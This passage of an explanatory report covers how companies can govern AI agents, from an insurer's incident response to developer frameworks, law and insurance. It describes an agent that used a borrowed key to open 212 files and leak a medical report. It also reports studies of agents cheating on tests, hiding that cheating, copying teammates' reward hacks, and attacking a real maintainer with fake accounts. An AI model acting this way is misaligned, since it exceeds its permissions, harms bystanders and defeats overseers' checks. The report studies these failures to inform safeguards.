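- **21:19.** The engineer sees in the log that the agent is still opening files, and calls the head of home claims.
- **21:24.** The head of home claims asks them to leave the agent running. The storm has brought in 3,000 claims, and the agent was only looking for an invoice.
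- **21:29.** Nobody has shown that the alarm is false. The duty officer suspends every copy of the agent and cancels both its login and the administrator's key.
- **21:40.** The engineer copies the logs, instructions and memory to storage that the claims team can't change.
- **22:05.** Two claims handlers start paying urgent claims by hand.
- **22:20.** The engineer finds that the agent opened 212 files and that the medical report has left the company. The duty officer records the time, because the insurer now has 72 hours to report a data breach.
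- **22:45.** The chief compliance officer calls the chief executive, the head of legal and the chair of the board's risk committee.
- **Monday, 09:00.** A lawyer asks the repair firm to delete the report and confirm this in writing.
- **Tuesday.** Engineers find that the agent's instructions told it to "obtain every document needed". They change this, remove keys from all claim notes and make the archive reject other people's keys. When they replay the incident on a test system, the agent asks a clerk for the invoice.
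- **Wednesday, 11:00.** The insurer reports the breach. The chief compliance officer and the head of security approve a restart with one copy of the agent and no outside email for a week.

The head of home claims was right about what the agent was trying to do. But the agent had used a key that nobody gave it, so the alarm was real, and the cause was misalignment.

The agent opened 212 files in 17 minutes, or about 12 a minute. At that rate, it could have opened about 8,100 if everyone had waited until 8 a.m. on Monday. If both half-hours allowed under OpenAI's limits had been used in full, it could have opened about 750.

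No escalation procedure would have kept the medical report inside the company, because the report left a minute before anyone received an alert. A technical limit that made the archive reject the borrowed key could have. The insurer should also reconsider the 15 minutes. The first row of the trigger table should probably allow no time before suspension, because the software had already identified whose key the agent was using and there was little left to investigate.

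### Reporting channels for staff

People will notice some problems that monitoring software misses, so a company needs a safe way for them to report what they see. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the developer's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, for example, lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between several recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer in charge of the policy. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

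Anthropic (2026) has also introduced a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This seems useful because someone who sees an agent doing something odd may not know whether it breaks a rule and may hesitate to make a formal accusation.

Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. Retaliation is often hard to prove. The insurer might leave a worried engineer out of the next project or give them a slightly worse review rather than dismiss them. For a year after a report, the insurer could require someone outside the engineer's management to approve any change in their pay or position. Statutory protections may also apply, including some specifically for staff at AI developers.

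Most reporting channels are too slow when an agent is already doing damage. The EU's whistleblowing rules, for example, give a company seven days to acknowledge a report. That may be reasonable for suspected false accounting, but staff also need a phone number that reaches the duty officer immediately. Anyone, including a contractor, should be able to call it to ask for the agent to be suspended, and nobody should be penalised for a false alarm raised in good faith.

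### How AI developers arrange it

Anthropic's version of the independent officer is its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who oversees the policy, approves relevant decisions on developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts and receives reports of breaches. The officer and the chief executive jointly make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. Since both must approve, the officer seems to have a veto, but the procedure doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects much of the board. The board and the trust must explicitly approve going ahead when the case for it depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is dangerous anyway.

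Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that the group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership makes the decision and can do so without the group, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A committee of the board can review the decision, but only the board itself can overrule the leadership.

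Google DeepMind's framework has become less specific about who reviews decisions. Version 2.0 named three councils that might do so, two at DeepMind and one at Google. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 refers only to an "appropriate governance function". The councils may still do the same work, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework who is responsible.

Developers also need rules for their own use of new models, which can do damage before any customer has access. Anthropic will publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones. This informs the public but doesn't require anyone's permission beforehand. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches its "Critical" threshold. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra model might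 have reached that level in cybersecurity and began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. Likewise, when an insurer tries out an agent on its own staff, the officer should be able to stop the trial as well as the launch.

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work for the research organisation SaferAI, rated the published frameworks of twelve companies. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, and scored each company from 0 to 100% on each one. Governance counts for a quarter of the overall score. The table shows the three developers discussed above and two others with notable governance scores:

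| Company | Overall | Governance | Executive risk officer | Challenge to management | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 25% | 10% or less | 50% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% | 0% | 10% or less | 0% |

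A company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance criterion would score 75%, so most of these companies could improve a lot by copying one another. The ratings cover only the companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promises. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, which came second on governance. Even Anthropic's officer didn't get full marks, partly because Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the role belongs to the first line or the second.

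Some of the scores are out of date because they assess Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The new version keeps the officer and the reporting channel, and gives the trust power to approve outside reviewers. However, its list of governance commitments no longer includes the incident procedures that earned Anthropic 50% on escalation. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May, explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. Its 30-minute rule came in August and might not raise its score, because OpenAI announced it outside the framework.

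### How firm is a promise to stop?

A company can keep a safety officer but remove the rule that the officer was supposed to enforce, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The 2024 version described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary, and the rewrite removed that promise.

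Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development mainly because of competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

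Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. The company had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve.

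Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was a weaker commitment than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic's staff don't always seem to have made this clear. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one critic recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic has now largely replaced hard barriers with its own judgement of whether the benefits exceed the risks. He still prefers an open change to quietly breaking the commitment later.

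Williams and Freund reach a similar view. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will use it as an excuse. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they value the detailed risk reports that the new policy requires. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that the model is safe. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such a case and Anthropic hasn't matched their safety. In other situations, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

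Anthropic's officer still approves deployments but has fewer grounds to cite when refusing one. The officer and the chief executive also propose policy changes, which the board approves after consulting the trust. The people who would have had to order a pause could therefore ask the board to remove that requirement.

A company may stop even when it has made no firm promise to. In summer 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra, OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it was still holding back its largest planned run of that type. The stop was real and expensive, but it came after something had gone wrong and OpenAI set its length, so it is little evidence of whether an officer could have forced a longer one on an unwilling leadership.

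The argument from competition is much weaker for a company that only uses AI. If the insurer suspends its claims agent for three days, customers wait longer and overtime costs rise, but no rival gains a decisive lead. Anthropic's trouble with thresholds is more relevant. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one, since that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A claims team that fears a suspension has the same reason to call an incident minor. The insurer's triggers should therefore depend on facts that software records, such as whose key the agent used, and the alarm should go to somebody outside the team. The insurer could also make the stop rule harder to change than its other policies by requiring a board vote and a 30-day wait, and by barring changes while an agent is suspended.

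## The case that companies using AI cannot contain these risks alone

Even if a company's stop rule takes a board vote and 30 days to change, a board that badly wants a launch can vote to change it. Sceptics think most safeguards that a company sets for itself have this weakness. They would keep the legal duties of companies that use AI but rely mainly on developers, governments and insurers to prevent the worst harm.

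### What a deployer cannot find out

An insurer that rents a model can't see what data the developer trained it on or what behaviour the training rewarded. It can only test the model, and testing is a poor way to find rare behaviour. Suppose its claims agent does something disastrous once in a million actions, such as sending out every file it can open. The insurer would need about 3 million realistic tests to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once before launch. Once in use, at 10,000 actions a day, the agent would first do it after about 100 days on average.

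If 1,000 companies used the same model as heavily, the fault would appear about ten times a day among them. Anyone who collected reports from all of them could notice it within a day or two, when nearly every company would not yet have encountered it. Only the developer or a public authority is likely to be able to collect those reports.

Even developers miss flaws in their models' safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, two governments and several outside firms spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of its Fable 5 model before launch. The model came out on 9 June 2026, and by 12 June the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic considers this bypass minor, because weaker models could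 find the same vulnerabilities, but it suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant. An insurer with a small team and a few weeks would probably find much less. The example concerns misuse, so it is only indirect evidence about misalignment. But rare misaligned behaviour may be even harder to search for, because testers don't know what they are looking for.

The developer can also change the product after the insurer has tested it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. When this happens, the user sees a notice and the request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. If an insurer's agent writes small programs to compare repair estimates, a model the insurer never tested might now be doing part of the work.

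### Who bears the loss

Suppose a company that manages medical records for hospitals is worth $400 million. A new AI agent would earn it $6 million a year but have a 0.2% chance each year of leaking the records of 20 million patients. If the leak does $200 of harm to each patient, the total is $4 billion. The company can pay only what it is worth, and the patients bear the rest. The company could spend $1 million a year on a safeguard that cuts the annual chance of a leak to 0.05%.

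| Average per year | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings after paying for the safeguard | $6 million | $5 million |
| Company's share of the expected loss | $0.8 million | $0.2 million |
| Total expected loss | $8 million | $2 million |
| Result for the company | +$5.2 million | +$4.8 million |
| Result for the company and patients together | −$2 million | +$3 million |

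The company does slightly better without the safeguard, although skipping it leaves the company and its patients together $5 million a year worse off. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can order it to pay but can't collect money it doesn't have. A larger fine wouldn't help, since in this calculation the owners already lose everything they have in the company. The threat of prison or a professional ban might affect the executives, but only if somebody could prove they were personally at fault.

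The developer may have little at stake either. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, vendors' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees. If the records company paid $1 million a year for the model, it could recover at most $1 million from the developer after a $4 billion leak, even if a fault in the model caused the leak. The patients could try to sue the developer directly, but they would have to show that the fault was in the model and not in how the company had set it up.

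### Programmes that reduce liability without reducing misconduct

American law often treats companies more leniently if they have a compliance programme, so even a company with no interest in safety may want one. Kimberly Krawiec's 2003 paper *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* argues that this leniency can be counterproductive. A company can easily copy the signs of a good programme, such as a code of conduct, training and a complaints procedure. Courts and regulators can't easily tell whether the programme works, particularly after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore adopt these measures, reduce its liability and continue the misconduct. Honest companies also have to pay for the measures, whether or not they work, because a company without them risks harsh treatment in court.

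Some of Krawiec's clearest examples come from harassment law. One court accepted an employer's defence because the employer had a policy, a two-hour training session and a complaints procedure that the employee hadn't used. In a case against the supermarket chain Publix, an employee complained informally to three managers. The court held that this didn't count as telling the company, because Publix's policy named other channels for complaints.

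An insurer could use an AI policy in the same way. If a clerk told three managers that the claims agent was opening strangers' files, but never filled in the incident form, the insurer might argue that it had a proper reporting system and that nobody had used it.

Krawiec objects that the law rewards compliance programmes without good evidence that they work, though she doesn't think most managers are insincere. She found only three large studies of programmes like those in the sentencing rules, and none showed that the programmes deter lawbreaking. American Banker's article makes a similar point about AI. Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, yet both companies collapsed in accounting scandals. Similarly, a bank can't rely on a ban on unapproved AI tools until it can show that its staff obey it.

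Courts very rarely reduce a convicted organisation's fine for having an effective programme, so lower fines can't explain much window-dressing. Prosecutors' decisions not to bring charges might explain more. The argument applies much better to some safeguards than to others. An outsider can test a technical limit by telling the agent to make a forbidden payment, but would find it hard to judge whether a committee that meets every month and never refuses anything is effective.

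### Laws on developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on the most advanced AI should regulate large developers rather than particular models or uses. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025) comes fairly close. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

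These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The plan must cover the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. By default, developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks every three months. A customer's compliance officer cannot manage such risks, because they can arise before the customer has heard of the model.

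All developers covered by SB 53 must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Large developers must also let employees raise such concerns anonymously within the company.

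Under SB 53, a single incident counts as a catastrophe only if the model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The $4 billion leak of medical records might not qualify if the agent had only emailed files that it had permission to read.

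Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed some types of incident to cover only those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for companies in the $500 million group. Incident reports are also exempt from California's public records law, so an insurer that uses an AI agent may never learn about a failure in another customer's agent that its own is about to repeat.

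New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that private citizens cannot sue under the Act. The final version also omits whistleblower protections and third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The department also supervises insurers and many banks, so it could hear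 about the same fault from a developer and from the banks and insurers that use the developer's model.

In the EU, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, promise to assess severe risks before and after release, to use independent evaluators in most cases, and to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for the models inside them. When a deployer's agent does harm, it may be unclear whether the model's developer must report it.

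### Government access and a model withdrawn overnight

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme for inspecting advanced models (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of classified tests of their cyber capabilities. These tests might identify a model that could attack a power grid, but an insurer won't learn from them whether the model respects payment limits. Nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing.

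Ten days later, on 12 June, after the Amazon report, the government issued an export control order requiring Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Commerce Department officials lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had built its new filter and, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned the next day.

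The episode shows that a government can stop a model everywhere within hours, which no customer's compliance officer could do. But the evidence of danger was weak if Anthropic's account is right, and careful customers lost access to the model along with careless ones. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

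The voluntary scheme hasn't yet provided one. According to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, officials reportedly finished the scheme in early August but kept it secret. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a sensible compromise in which the government could publish the capability level that triggers a review but keep its tests classified, much as it has published the encryption strengths that trigger export controls.

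If the insurer's claims agent had relied on Fable 5, it would have stopped on a Friday evening, perhaps with some payments half finished, and stayed off for 19 days. At 700 payments a day, people or another model would have had to handle 13,300 payments. Anthropic's other models kept working, so an insurer that had already tested its agent on one of them could have switched that night. An unprepared insurer would have had to either let the backlog grow or use an untested model, with the claims team pressing for the untested model. Testing a second model and practising manual payments in advance therefore protects against bad decisions as well as delay.

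### Liability and insurance

Compulsory insurance could correct the records company's incentives. If the law required cover for the full $4 billion, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $8 million a year without the safeguard and $2 million with it. The company would lose money on the agent unless it bought the safeguard. Its insurer would also have a reason to check that the safeguard worked.

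Insurers used to cover many AI losses under policies that didn't mention AI, but they are now more likely to exclude them explicitly, according to the law firm Fenwick. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The main one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. The definition of generative AI quoted in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", is broad enough to include almost any model that produces text or code. The exclusions are optional, but a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal (2026) has seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators to let them use all three standard forms.

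What a company loses depends on the type of harm. Suppose the claims agent tells a customer it is safe to turn the power back on in a flooded kitchen, and the customer dies of an electric shock. A general liability policy would normally cover the family's claim, but might not if it contains the exclusion. A leak of medical files is more likely to fall under a cyber policy. Jones Day (2026) adds that property and cyber policies may cover some business interruptions, and that directors' insurance may cover claims that a company overstated what its AI could do. The insurer therefore needs to compare each policy it holds with the list of things its agents can do. Its internal policy on deploying agents could require this before launch.

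Insurers have reasons to be cautious. A report by Gallagher Re and MIT, cited in American Banker's article, found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The growth probably started from a very low base, but it leaves insurers with little history from which to set prices. Claims are also harder to plan for when customers share a model. If 1,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of a claim in a given year, their insurer can plan for about ten claims. If they all depend on one model, the insurer might have no claims for decades and then 1,000 in a week. Governments may have to cover the largest losses, as some do for nuclear accidents and terrorism.

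### What only the deployer knows

Developers, governments and insurers all lack information that the deployer has. A developer can't tell that an engineer once pasted an administrator's key into a claim note, that the claims agent reads those notes, or that the document archive accepts the key. It usually doesn't know whose records the agent can open. New York's governor conceded part of this point when signing the RAISE Act, in a memo accepting that a developer may know little about an incident with a model that somebody else has modified (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

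Technical limits also let a deployer prevent a good deal of harm without knowing anything about the model's training. They help less with agents that need wide access to be useful, such as one that searches all claims for patterns of fraud.

Regulators will hold the deployer responsible. The UK's data protection regulator has already rejected the excuse that the agent did it, and American Banker's article warns that courts are placing liability on the organisation that deploys the AI. An insurer that left safety to the developer would still answer for the result, and could probably recover only a year's fees under its contract.

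The arguments about incentives and appearance survive this reply better than the argument about knowledge, because a company that knows how to prevent harm may still prefer not to pay for it. But they support inspections and compulsory insurance for deployers at least as well as they support shifting the burden to developers, who also profit from launching quickly. The sceptics are most convincing about harm that a single deployer can't detect or can't pay for:

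| Harm | Who can do most to prevent it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The claims agent pays the wrong people | Deployer | It sets the payment limits and bears the loss |
| The agent leaks one customer's medical file | Deployer, under data protection law | It controls access, but the customer suffers much of the harm |
| A small company's agent leaks 20 million patients' records | Deployer, under pressure from inspectors or a compulsory insurer | It controls access but couldn't pay for the harm |
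| The same rare fault affects agents at 1,000 companies | Developer, with the help of incident reports | It can see the pattern and repair the model |
| A criminal uses a model to attack a hospital | Developer and the state | The hospital may have no connection with the model |
| A model escapes its developer's control before release | Developer and the state | No deployer has the model yet |

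## Do AI agents follow company rules?

A rule such as "never split a payment to stay under the limit" is easy to write but of little use unless the agent obeys it. People who would extend existing compliance programmes to agents assume that agents will mostly follow the rules, as trained staff do. Most tests so far involve agents that write software or attempt security challenges, where researchers can easily check whether an agent broke a rule. Paying insurance claims is different work, so these results are only a rough guide to how agents would behave there.

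### Rules that agents understand and still break

When AI agents break company rules, they have often understood them, so writing clearer rules will not always solve the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave five leading models security challenges with stated limits. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five broke the limits and that most would not admit it when asked. UK AISI had not prompted any of them to cheat, and its counts are probably too low because the AI monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

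Telling an agent not to cheat can have little effect. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives older figures for a programming task on which agents cheated in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%. The rate was 95% when the prompt told agents to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

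Instructions may work better now. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Mantas Mazeika, a researcher at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, says that a line such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage cheating, because developers have trained models to follow instructions "almost to a fault". But Mazeika warns that imprecise wording can have unintended consequences, and that smarter models may find new ways around a restriction. For example, an agent told not to split a payment might ask the claimant to submit two claims.

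### How one accepted cheat spreads

The same rule can work well in one setting and fail almost completely in another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing each design and analysis in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to tamper with the tests or write code tailored to them, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task, so they had an easy, honest alternative to cheating.

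In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. The rule stayed the same, and Vaid varied what else the agents saw:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
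| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unmarked cheat, with an honest teammate's warning in the team chat | 21% |
| An accepted cheat, with the same kind of warning | 82% |

The figures come from several experiments, so small differences mean little. Anyone who writes instructions for agents should be worried by the second row. The sentence only described how the checking worked, and no reasonable employee would take it as permission to cheat. An insurer could easily tell its claims agent something similar, for example that a claim counts as closed once the payment system accepts the payment.

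Catching a cheat also didn't stop others from copying it. Vaid's AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Similarly, if a clerk reverses a split payment and leaves the details in notes that every copy of the claims agent reads, the copies may learn the trick from them. Removing the notes might help, though Vaid didn't test this. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

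Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating didn't carry over to the networks' second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in a separate experiment, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. Starting each claim with a fresh copy of the agent may therefore be an easy precaution.

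Cheating can also start without a planted cheater. In a Google DeepMind case study described by tbreak, 100 agents were working on mathematical conjectures when one found a flaw in the software that checked their proofs. Fake solutions spread to all the remaining open problems in 27 minutes. Other agents audited the fakes and filed complaints, but according to Vaid they had no tools to stop the spread. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson similarly concludes from three real incidents that individually safe agents are often unsafe as a group.

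Vaid's study has important limits. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, most experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Results also varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so which models cheat more may depend on the setting.

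### A test agent that acted against real people

In July 2026, UK AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards Anthropic uses in its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to tamper with a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt did no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

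The model had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so the attack could have been an honest error. To check, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) took the summary of its work that the agent had just before the attack. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was in fact a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the agent continue in a simulation, where it could not harm anyone.

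The agent continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. But when the researchers asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. The agent could therefore answer a question about the rules correctly and still act against its own answer. An insurer that quizzes its claims agent on company policy may learn very little about how the agent will handle claims.

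An explicit prohibition worked much better than the facts alone. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the agent carried on in only 3 of 25 runs (12%). A company would normally put such a rule in the agent's main instructions, where it might work even better. But 12% is far too high a rate for an action that could do serious harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues think the agent engaged in something like motivated reasoning. It treated weak evidence as proof that the maintainer was simulated, and its bad arguments always supported the conclusion that let it finish the task. An AI agent handling claims might similarly decide that an odd-looking claimant must be a test account, so the payment rules don't apply. Rules with vague exceptions, such as "except in urgent cases", probably make this kind of reasoning easier.

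Mythos 5 was an extreme case. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the task, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models 0–13% of the time. Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges, each with a defined target, and recorded how often they tried to attack an outsider:

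| Model | Tried to carry out the attack | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
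| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult. It might behave worse where breaking the rule is easy, as it would be for a claims agent with a working login to the payment system. All these results come from security challenges, which reward finding a way in, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim they apply to other work.

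### Evidence that instructions and training help

Instructions work well against some kinds of rule-breaking. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that these two models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex. An insurer could tell its claims agent to list every document it could not open. That rule seems easier to follow than a ban on splitting payments, because the agent can obey it and still close the claim.

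How a developer trains a model also affects how it behaves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not its results on separate audits. A company buying a model can't retrain it this way, but it can ask the developer whether the model also did well on tests unlike its training.

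Anthropic found that biased reasoning like Mythos 5's has decreased across its models over time, and suspects that newer training is the reason. It also admits that it saw no warning of misalignment this severe in its pre-release audits.

In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) tested a compliance check that a deployer could set up itself. Before each important action, their agents had to identify the action, review the company's rules, reason about whether it complied, and then proceed, correct themselves or escalate to a person. The rules would be familiar to a compliance officer. For example, orders above $10,000 needed human approval, and agents could contact only verified suppliers. In a supermarket supply chain test with four scenarios, each run ten times, the agents made the right decision in 38 of 40 runs (95%). The check added about 0.65 seconds per action.

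With only 40 runs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. Bandara and colleagues tested only one workflow, and didn't report how often the same agents made the right decision without the procedure. They also stress that the agents never escalated without good reason, but failing to escalate is the more dangerous mistake. In one of the ten runs with a $45,000 order, the agent didn't escalate when required. If the claims agent failed as often with its 200 larger payments a day, 20 a day would go out without approval, whereas a technical limit in the payment system would hold all 200.

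In both wrong decisions, the agent found the correct rules and noticed the conflict, but reasoned its way to the wrong conclusion. Bandara and colleagues recommend a second layer of fixed controls where a company needs certainty. Their procedure still seems worth using for rules that are hard to program, such as treating vulnerable customers with care, and it leaves a written record that compliance staff can review.

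### What the gap between models means for a buyer

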